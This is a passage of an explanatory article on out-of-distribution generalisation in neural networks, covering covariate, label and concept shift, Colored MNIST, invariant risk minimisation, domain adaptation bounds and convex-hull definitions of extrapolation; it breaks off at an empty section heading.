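# Out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks: definitions, benchmarks and the appeal to low-dimensional structure

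## Why success on training data does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on data that differ in kind from its training data. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays may be used at a hospital with different scanners, or a network trained on photographs may be given drawings. Some models keep working in such cases and others fail badly, and the accuracy their developers measured beforehand often does not predict which will happen. OOD detection is the separate problem of recognising an unfamiliar input and withholding an answer, which a system may do well without knowing the right answer.

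### Error under one distribution and under another

Most of the research concerns supervised learning. A developer collects inputs x with their correct labels y, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and chooses a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average error on these examples. Ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimises the unweighted average error, is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

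A network can reach zero training error by memorising, so the developer also keeps some examples back and tests on those. The held-out score means something because of an assumption: training and test examples are independent draws from one probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). Under that assumption the score estimates the expected error of the network h,

err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] for (x, y) drawn from P,

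and the estimate improves as the test set grows. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the shared distribution as a "contract" that deployment often breaks. Once in use, the network receives inputs from some other distribution Q, and the quantity that matters is err_Q(h). Data from P are in-distribution (ID) and data from Q are out-of-distribution. The two may differ in which inputs turn up, in how common each label is, or in the rule that links input to label.

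The gap between ID and OOD error can be large even when Q contains nothing new. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of daylight photographs wrong and 40% of night photographs. If night photographs make up 2% of P, its ID error is about 1.8%. If they make up half of Q, the same classifier's OOD error is 20.5%. In this example, the developer has some night photographs and could measure the error on them separately.

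The problem is worse when Q reaches outside the support of P, the set of inputs to which P gives any probability. Zhao gives a short proof that training data alone then guarantee nothing. Let A be a region to which Q gives some probability and P gives none. Take two labelling rules that agree everywhere outside A and disagree everywhere inside it. Training data from P are the same under both rules, so the learner produces the same network either way, and at each point of A that network is wrong under at least one rule. Its probabilities of making an error in A under the two rules therefore add up to at least Q(A), the probability of A under Q, so under one of the rules it errs with probability at least Q(A)/2. Only an assumption that connects P with Q can rule out this error.

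### Two rules that fit the same photographs

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a case so simple that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail on it. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using training images in which the top-left pixel happens always to be red. It is then given an image where that pixel is yellow. If x is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and y is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one, the network might have learned x, but it might equally have learned x XOR y. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

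| Image | Top-left pixel | Answer under "x" | Answer under "x XOR y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | cat | cat |
| dog | red | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | dog | cat |

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using images in which one particular pixel is always red. One rule labels the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. Another labels it correctly when the pixel is red but gives the opposite label when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training image and get a perfect score on held-out images from the same distribution, P, and more images with red pixels would not distinguish them. If the pixel is always yellow, the first rule makes no errors and the second is always wrong, even though cats and dogs are as common as before. The classical theorems of learning theory do not help choose between the rules, because they guarantee low error under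 P for any rule that fits enough examples, and both rules do.

The XOR rule is needlessly complicated only relative to a particular choice of basic terms. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue thereafter. Every green emerald so far is also grue. To people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" would be the contrived term with a date in its definition. The same problem arises with the photographs. Define z = x XOR y and suppose the network can easily read z and y off an image. The XOR rule is then simply z, while the plain distinction between cats and dogs becomes z XOR y.

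So to explain OOD success, we have to specify which hypotheses training favours among those that fit the training data, and which features that preference is defined in terms of. Aaronson and colleagues propose that training favours rules that depend on few features, or on few directions in the input space, and they prove a theorem about when such a preference is enough for OOD success.

In experiments, networks do settle on one rule or the other. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains models to judge whether strings of parentheses are valid, a task where a model could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing marks, while the nesting rule also requires the marks to nest properly. The string ")(" passes the counting rule and fails the nesting rule. The OOD test consists entirely of strings like this, scored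 against the nesting rule, so a model that learned nesting gets 100% and a model that consistently applies the counting rule gets 0%.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of medical pathology and failed in new hospitals. Such factors are called spurious features because they predict the label in training, but their link to the label changes elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network on external data is not enough to ensure that it relies on the pathology.

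Researchers call a problem underspecified when the data and the training procedure are compatible with several different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) treats this as a natural consequence of having more parameters than data points, as modern networks usually do. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, ID accuracy is not a reliable guide for choosing the model that will do best OOD. How much this matters in practice varies. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, reports a fairly small average standard deviation in OOD performance, 2.6% against 2.0% for ID performance, after excluding two datasets with unusually small test groups. It suggests that having several training sources per dataset, and using an OOD validation set to choose models, may have removed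 much of the ambiguity.

The extra information can also come from the design of the model. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) find that the choice of input features, label encoding and model class determines OOD error but barely affects ID performance. Two developers who make different choices could therefore get the same held-out score but release networks that behave differently outside the range of the training data.

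### Dimensions, manifolds and subspaces

Many explanations of why networks nonetheless succeed appeal to geometry. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. This list corresponds to one point in a space with 3,072 axes, and the number of axes is called the ambient dimension. Almost none of the points in this space look like recognisable images, and choosing the numbers at random produces coloured static. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the images in a dataset as lying on a manifold, a curved structure with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

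A coiled spring is an example of a manifold, because the wire looks like a straight line up close. Its ambient dimension is three because it sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a single number, the distance along the wire, fixes any position on it. A subspace, such as an infinite line or plane through the origin, must be flat everywhere and contain the origin. The span of a set of points is the smallest subspace that contains them all, which for the spring is the whole three-dimensional space.

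The spring therefore has dimension one or three, depending on the measure. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard tool for finding the directions along which points spread most, would give three. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) explains that PCA finds one linear rank for the whole dataset, while intrinsic dimension is the fewest degrees of freedom needed to describe the data locally. For images, the intrinsic dimension is small. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) cites estimates of about 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 19 for SVHN (house numbers) and 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

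The same vocabulary applies inside a network, where each layer turns the input into a new vector, its representation of that input. In a classifier, everything after the representation just before the output amounts to a linear classifier (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021, *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*).

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters in the current line along a curve much like the spring. The model must track this count to break lines at a fixed width. The researchers averaged its internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve. The count therefore has intrinsic dimension one, in a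 six-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. A linear formula recovers the count from the vectors very well (R² of 0.985), even though the curve is not a straight line.

Intrinsic dimension can also describe a network's weights. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) uses it to mean the smallest number of adjustable parameters needed to train a model, which is different from the shape of data or representations.

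### Three meanings of low-dimensional structure

"The problem is really low-dimensional" can mean that the data lie on or near a set of low intrinsic dimension (the manifold hypothesis). It can also mean that the correct rule depends on only a few directions of the input, so that f(x) = g(Wx) for some matrix W with few rows; the span of those rows is the relevant subspace. Or it can mean that a trained network's representations occupy few dimensions. Authors switch freely between these meanings. *Dataset Distillation* starts from the manifold hypothesis and then analyses tasks whose answer depends on a few directions. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) explains ordinary generalisation by the dimension of representations, and *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind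 of explanation to OOD data.

Training data can be low-dimensional even when the rule that determines the labels is not. If someone measures a room's temperature only along a straight wire, the measurements lie on a line, but the temperature in the rest of the room may depend on height, distance to the window and much else. Similarly, the red-pixel photographs lie in a flat slice of image space because one pixel is fixed, so we cannot tell from them whether the label depends on that pixel.

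A network's output can depend on a direction in which its training data never vary. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, show this with linear regression. If f = w₁x + w₂y is fitted to data in which y is always 0, the term w₂y contributes nothing to any training prediction, so the gradient with respect to w₂ is zero and gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value. If that value is 0.5, the term adds 1 to the output at a test point with y = 2, a change unrelated to the training data. For two-layer networks, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the output can change steeply in directions perpendicular to the data subspace, and more steeply the lower the dimension of that subspace.

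Labels can follow a low-dimensional rule even when the data are not low-dimensional. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs that spread through all d dimensions of the space, with labels that depend on a single coordinate. Such a rule does not always lead the network to learn a low-dimensional representation. When training starts from very small weights, the first layer becomes nearly insensitive to the uninformative directions. This compression does not occur in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values.

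Data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold keep a low intrinsic dimension at every layer, because a typical network with fixed weights can stretch distances only by a bounded factor and so cannot turn a curve into a surface. The representations can still span more linear dimensions than the data, since a layer whose units switch on at different points along a straight line bends that line into a path through many dimensions. If the data lie only near the manifold, the network may also magnify the small departures from it.

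A low-dimensional representation does not show that the data are low-dimensional or that the rule depends on only a few input dimensions. Suppose the data points fill a thousand-dimensional space, and each is labelled "inside" or "outside" according to its distance from the centre. A network could represent each point by that distance alone, which is a single number, even though the distance depends on all thousand coordinates.

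A network's representation can be low-dimensional even when the labels follow no rule. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all the labels replaced by random ones. Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels, and their last-layer representations of the training images collapsed towards a single point per class. Ten points span at most nine dimensions around their average, so this is about as low-dimensional as a ten-class representation gets. With the true labels, three training algorithms all produced the collapse, but the networks differed notably in their accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

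## Definitions by what changes in the probability distribution

If OOD data are simply data from any distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, the term covers both a slightly larger share of night photographs and a complete reversal of the labels. Researchers therefore sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y has changed. That distribution factors in two ways:

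P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays fixed. The mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same chance of each label as before. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common among a clinic's patients but looks the same on a scan as before. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, if the user of a spam filter starts to want newsletters they used to mark as spam, the correct label for the same email changes.

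These categories overlap. Suppose that 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a certain mark on their scans. If 10% of patients are ill, then half of those with the mark are ill. If half of all patients are ill, the figure is 90%. This is label shift, because the prevalence of the disease has changed while the frequency of the mark within each group has not, but P(Y | X) has changed as well. Calling it label shift mainly states what remains stable. Zhao lists each kind of shift with its stable part, and says the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the stable part is believable.

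Researchers agree less on the vocabulary than on the formulas. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as above but uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably, and both terms include the arrival of new classes. Its example is a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Any label the classifier can give is wrong, so Tamang and colleagues want models to reject some inputs as well as generalise to others. Zhao uses "semantic shift" for nearly the opposite case, in which the underlying task stays the same and some nuisance factor changes.

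In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, more parts can change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split one step of interaction into the starting state, the observation, the execution of the agent's policy, the environment's response and the reward. They find that the ranking of methods depends on which part changes. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in the observations or in how the policy is executed, so those studies don't support a general claim of robustness to distribution shift.

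### Shift inside and outside the support

Covariate shift requires P(Y | X = x) to be the same in training and at test. But if the training distribution gives no probability to x or its surroundings, it does not determine P(Y | X = x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift can therefore take arbitrary values when the training and test supports do not match. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the red-pixel photographs do not determine how the yellow-pixel ones should be labelled.

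Chen and Xia's remedy is to compare each training input with nearby test inputs. They pair the inputs using optimal transport, which moves the probability of one distribution onto another so that the average distance moved is as small as possible. An added entropy term makes the solution unique. The average distance between paired inputs measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift. Suppose the training and test photographs differ only in the colour of that pixel. Without the entropy term, the method pairs each red-pixel photograph with its own yellow-pixel copy. The labels agree, so concept shift is zero, and covariate shift is the distance between red and yellow in one pixel.

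Inside the support, a developer can collect more examples of the inputs that will appear at test time, or weight each example by Q(x)/P(x) so that the training average matches the test average. Outside the support, P(x) is zero, so this weight does not exist. Reweighting can fail even inside the support. Zhai (2025) concludes in *Contextures*, a thesis on representation learning, that such heuristics usually do not work as expected.

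Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, apply the same distinction to features of the input. They assume that some features determine the label in the same way in training and at test. Each value z of the remaining features either occurs in only one of the two distributions, or occurs in both but may have a different link to the label. Diversity shift measures how much probability falls on values that occur on one side only, and correlation shift measures the changed links. With p for training and q for test,

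D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over z where p(z)·q(z) = 0,

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over z where p(z)·q(z) ≠ 0.

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the influence of values that are rare in either distribution.

Under the older categories, a picture of a cow on a beach is a covariate shift, because the animal is still a cow and P(Y | X) has not changed for the picture as a whole. Under the newer ones, the answer depends on the training set. If it contained a few beach pictures, mostly of camels, this is correlation shift, because the link between beach and label has changed. If it contained no beaches, this is diversity shift.

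Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) still use this split in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. They describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and test only diversity shift, not changes in how a spurious feature relates to the target. They removed connected regions from 40 regression datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed regions. A model that adds up smooth functions of one or two features lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, which uses decision trees.

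### Colored MNIST

The standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They took images of handwritten digits, labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. Next they coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with probability 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

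A colour rule assigns the label 1 to red digits and 0 to green ones, while a shape rule assigns 1 to digits 5–9 regardless of colour.

| Domain | Colour swapped | Colour rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Training | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |

The two training domains have 30,000 images each, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so the colour rule averages 85% accuracy in training.

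No rule based on the image can beat that average on fresh images from the training domains. The colour and shape rules disagree on some images, such as a green 7. On these images, colour gives the correct label 57% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other, so always following colour gives the highest training accuracy. At test, shape is right on 96% of these images, but more data from the training domains would only strengthen the evidence for following colour.

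Green 7s occur in training, so nothing here is outside the support. The probability that a green 7 has the label 1 rises from 43% and 25% in the training domains to 96% at test. This is concept shift for the whole image and correlation shift for the colour feature. With a single training domain (10% swapped) and the same test domain, the formula for correlation shift gives 0.8 for colour alone. Ye and colleagues estimated 0.67 from features learned by a network, with a diversity shift of 0.00. When they kept the link between colour and label fixed and added blue at test, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.00 and a diversity shift of 0.93.

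Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM, which is ordinary training on the pooled data, and it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains but only 17.1% on the test domain. Since 87.4% is higher than any rule can be expected to achieve on new images from those training domains, the network had probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels as well as learning to use colour.

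### Average and worst-case error over unseen domains

In domain generalisation, a developer has data from several training domains and none from the domains where the model will be used. (In domain adaptation, by contrast, they typically also have unlabelled inputs from the test domain.) One way to define success is the average error over unseen domains, which requires some view of how common each kind of domain is. Arjovsky and colleagues use the worst case instead:

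R_OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R_e(f),

where R_e(f) is the error of model f in domain e and E_all is the set of domains that might occur.

The two definitions can rank the same models differently. Suppose there are ten new domains built like Colored MNIST, and colour matches the label 95% of the time in nine of them and 10% of the time in the tenth. The colour rule has a higher average accuracy than the shape rule, 86.5% against 75%, but its worst accuracy is 10%, against 75% for the shape rule. A company that can tolerate one bad site in ten might reasonably choose differently from a hospital network that cannot.

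The worst case also depends on which domains are allowed. If the set includes every possible labelling, no model does well. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the set of all mixtures of the training domains, which amounts to minimising the error in the worst of them. On Colored MNIST, group DRO still favours colour, because a classifier that uses colour has a worst training error of 20%, compared with 25% for one that uses shape. Ye and colleagues found that group DRO reached only 32.5% test accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ERM in their set-up.

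*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) enlarges the set by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. With a weight of 2 on the domain with 20% of colours swapped and −1 on the domain with 10%, the colour rule's error becomes 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, so shape now has the lower error, still at 25%. These weights correspond to a real distribution with 30% of colours swapped. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, which matches the test domain exactly. The method suits Colored MNIST unusually well because the test domain differs from the training domains in the same direction as they differ from each other. A simpler version, which penalises the variance of the training errors, reached 56.3% in Ye and colleagues' tests.

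More recently, *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) bounded the number of training domains needed, assuming little about how domains are related except that some model in the class has reasonably low error across them. The bound depends on a "domain shattering dimension", which measures how complex the collection of domains is. If every domain is close to one of a few representative domains, this dimension is at most the number of representatives, and if all domains are similar, a single one suffices.

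### Invariance across domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every training domain, in the hope that the link will hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues motivate it with a small example. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The domains differ in σ². A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every domain. A regression on both variables has coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. The coefficient on X₂ is 10/11 when σ² = 10 and 20/21 when σ² = 20, so ERM relies mostly on X₂, which is an effect of Y. If X₂ is set to a million at test time regardless of Y, ERM's predictions become useless, while predictions from X₁ alone are unaffected.

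To extend this to neural networks, IRM splits the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that acts on it, and solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v ∘ Φ) for every training domain e.

This constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible one for that representation in each training domain separately. On Colored MNIST, it excludes colour only when the error measure R_e scores the predicted probabilities, as the standard cross-entropy loss does. Red implies label 1 with probability 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the best predicted probability differs between them. If R_e counted only wrong answers, "red means 1" would be the best classifier in both domains, and the constraint would not exclude colour.

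The constraint is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the network's output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient is zero if slightly scaling the output up or down would not reduce the error in that domain. A network that uses only colour cannot have a zero gradient in both domains, because the right confidence is 80% in one and 90% in the other. On Colored MNIST, the penalised network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only greyscale images. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across enough varied training domains carries over to new ones, but they could not prove a comparable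 result for nonlinear models.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialised algorithms and found that none consistently beat it on both diversity and correlation shift, in line with results from DomainBed, an earlier benchmark suite. IRM had the best score on Colored MNIST, 60.2% against 29.9% for ERM. But on CelebA, a set of face photographs, it scored 85.4% against ERM's 87.2%. On NICO, which has animals and vehicles in varied settings, its 1.2-point lead was within the margin of error. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, it stayed within 0.6 points of ERM. For the Colored MNIST comparison, Ye and colleagues chose each method's settings using data from the test domain, as earlier work on IRM had done. A developer facing an unseen domain could not do that.

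Some of the failures have clear explanations. Under pure covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same in every domain, so the whole input counts as an invariant representation, and *Risk Extrapolation* points out that IRM then has no reason to improve on ERM. Other failures concern the penalty or the choice of domains. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical penalty fails most clearly in versions of Colored MNIST where colour is the stable feature and the digit is not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another coloured version of MNIST, dividing the data into domains in two ways. IRM never beat ERM, even though a greyscale model worked perfectly, which shows that there was a stable feature for IRM to find.

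### Bounds from the distance between distributions

A different approach tries to guarantee low test error from a measured distance between the training and test inputs. Its best-known result is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. For a class H of two-way classifiers and any h in H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ*.

Here D is the discrepancy, the largest value of |Pr_P[g(x) ≠ g′(x)] − Pr_Q[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]| over all pairs g, g′ in H. It is large if some pair of classifiers disagrees much more often under one distribution than under the other. The joint error λ* is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) over all g in H.

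To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[h ≠ h*]. By the definition of D, the probability that they disagree is at most D higher on test inputs than on training inputs. They can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong there, so Pr_P[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

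Colored MNIST shows that this bound can be uninformative. Let H contain only the colour rule and the shape rule. They disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so D is 0.375. The shape rule has the lower joint error, 0.25 + 0.25, so λ* is 0.5. The bound on test error is then 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025 for colour and 1.125 for shape. Both exceed 1, so neither limits the test error. The colour rule also gets the lower bound, although its true test error is 0.90 and that of the shape rule is 0.25. This happens because D and λ* are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound always ranks them by training error.

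Aaronson and colleagues object that D can reach its maximum of 1 when only an irrelevant pixel changes. The plain cat-or-dog rule and the XOR rule always agree on red-pixel photographs and always disagree on yellow-pixel ones, so D = 1 if H contains both. The bound is then useless even for the plain rule, because it has to cover all of H, and any bound that treats the two rules alike must allow for the XOR rule's test error of 1. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the distributions only on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use.

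A small discrepancy does not guarantee low test error either. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and at test but every label is reversed, D is zero and a classifier that was perfect in training is always wrong at test. The bound accounts for this through λ*, which is 1 in this case, but a developer cannot calculate λ* without test labels. Together with the earlier support argument, this means that labelled training data cannot guarantee low test error, even with unlabelled test inputs added, without some assumption about how the training and test labels are related. Zhao notes that methods that train a representation to hide which domain an input came from can reduce D while increasing λ*, for instance by removing information that the label depends on. Zhao also describes testable learning, a more recent line of work in which the learner may reject the test sample if it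 fails a check.

The bound remains in use despite these weaknesses. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends it to models that first predict human-readable concepts and then the label, by adding a term for errors in the concepts. Chen and Xia replace the discrepancy with their transport-based measures. For outputs between 0 and 1 and absolute error, their result implies that

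test error ≤ training error + L · (covariate shift) + (concept shift),

where L is the most that the network's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Because L belongs to the particular network, this bound can distinguish the two rules for cats and dogs. If red and yellow are one unit apart and the entropy term is again left out, the XOR rule needs an L of at least 1, and the bound is useless for it. A network with an L of 0.01 could lose at most 0.01. But ordinary training gives no assurance that L is small, especially in directions along which the training data never vary.

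## Definitions by distance from the training data

The definitions so far compare two distributions. But a developer has only a finite sample from the training distribution, and a new input can lie far from every example in that sample even when it comes from the same distribution. Some researchers therefore define novelty by where a test point lies relative to the training points. They say a model interpolates when the test point is inside the region the training points cover and extrapolates when it is outside, though they disagree about how to draw that region.

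### The convex hull and the samples needed to fill it

The most exact definition uses the convex hull. For training points x₁, …, x_N this is the set of all weighted averages

λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

For numbers on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest number to the largest. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In higher dimensions, a computer can test whether a new point is in the hull by searching for a weighted average of the training points that equals it exactly.

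Some points are easy to cover with a convex hull. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, start from a 1963 result by Wendel about distributions that are symmetric around a centre. The probability that the hull of n random points from such a distribution contains the centre equals the probability of getting at least d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, where d is the dimension. So 2d points give an even chance of covering the centre, or only 200 points in 100 dimensions.

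A typical new point, however, is far from the centre. Suppose each of the d coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance from the centre is then a sum of d terms that average 1, so most points lie about √d away, or 10 units in 100 dimensions. Draw a flat boundary through the new point, at right angles to the line that joins it to the centre. If every training point is on the centre's side of this boundary, so is every weighted average of them, and the new point is outside the hull. In the 100-dimensional example, the probability that a single training point falls beyond the boundary is the probability that a normal variable exceeds 10 standard deviations, about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. An even chance that the hull contains the new point therefore requires at least 6.6 × 10²² training points.

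Hayakawa and colleagues prove that this simple argument is nearly the whole story for any distribution. Let α be the smallest probability of any half-space that contains the new point (statisticians call this the Tukey depth), and let N be the smallest sample that covers the point with probability at least one half. Then

1/2 ≤ αN ≤ 3d + 1.

The left-hand inequality is the boundary argument, and the right-hand one limits how far off it can be. For a normal distribution and a new point at distance √d, the bounds are:

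| Dimensions | N is at least | N is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 130,000 | 16 million |
| 30 | 23 million | 4.2 billion |
| 100 | 6.6 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

Between 10 and 30 dimensions, each extra dimension multiplies the lower bound by about 1.7. The growth rate depends on the distribution. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the number needed for their convex hull to fill a fraction e⁻ˣ of the volume grows like (d/2x)^(d/2), which is faster than exponential. Filling half of a 100-dimensional ball would take more than 10⁹⁰ points, because almost all of its volume is close to the surface. A cube needs far fewer points if they are chosen randomly from its corners, since the hull of more than about 1.21^d of them fills most of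 the cube.

### Ordinary test images outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used the convex hull definition to challenge the common belief that networks succeed by interpolating. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, they concluded that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training set.

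Their opening theorem contains an error, but it doesn't undermine this conclusion, because the correct threshold makes coverage even harder to reach. The theorem puts the threshold for points in a ball at 2^(d/2)/d samples, with the probability of coverage tending to 0 below that number and to 1 above it. In 100 dimensions that would be about 11 trillion samples, whereas the result of Bonnet and colleagues implies 10⁹⁰. At around 2^(d/2) samples, the first few points begin to fall inside the hull of the others, which is a much weaker condition than covering most new points.

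Balestriero and colleagues ran simulations with three kinds of data to find out which dimension matters. The first came from a normal distribution that filled the whole space. The second lay on a single curve that wound through more and more dimensions. The third came from a normal distribution on a four-dimensional flat set, which they placed in larger and larger spaces. New points on the curve became harder to cover as it wound through more dimensions, even though its intrinsic dimension was always one. Enlarging the space around the flat set had no effect. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that the difficulty depends on d*, the dimension of the smallest flat set that contains all the data (the set need not pass through the origin). For the coiled spring described earlier, d* is three.

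Even tiny variations count towards d*. Stretching or squashing the data along some direction does not change which points are in the hull, because the same weights still reproduce them. If photographs lie close to a ten-dimensional flat set but camera noise shifts every pixel slightly, d* is the number of pixels, and a new photograph is no more likely to fall inside the hull than if the noise were large.

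The value of d* alone also does not determine whether a new point lies in the convex hull of the data. Points on a circle have a d* of only two, yet a new point on the circle never lies in the hull of the others, no matter how many there are. It lies just outside the straight line between its two neighbours, and more data can bring it arbitrarily close to that line. The same is true of the outputs of any layer that scales its vectors to unit length.

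Balestriero and colleagues then turned to real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They kept either a central patch of each image or a smoothed, shrunken copy, and varied the number of pixel values up to 147. The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially and became negligible well before the full image size. They repeated the test on the 512-number representation of ResNet-18, a standard image network that had been through training on ImageNet, using 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen coordinates:

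| Data | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull in all 512 coordinates is also inside it in any 30 of them, so the shares for the whole layer cannot be higher than those in the last column. Learned features did not always put more test images inside the hull. With random linear projections of the pixels instead, 15% of CIFAR test images and 22% of ImageNet test images were inside it at 30 coordinates.

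*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 test images at about 27% of the diameter of the training set's convex hull. It suggests that a network's decision boundaries inside the hull continue outside it, and that test images are near enough to the hull that the boundaries have little distance over which to become inaccurate. However, it is not obvious that 27% of the diameter is a short distance.

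All of these are held-out images drawn in the same way as the training images. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that successful networks routinely extrapolate, that extrapolation need not hurt performance, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. The last conclusion matters most for OOD research, because if practically every in-distribution test point counts as extrapolation, the label cannot distinguish a familiar hospital from an unfamiliar one.

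### Nearness in a compressed representation

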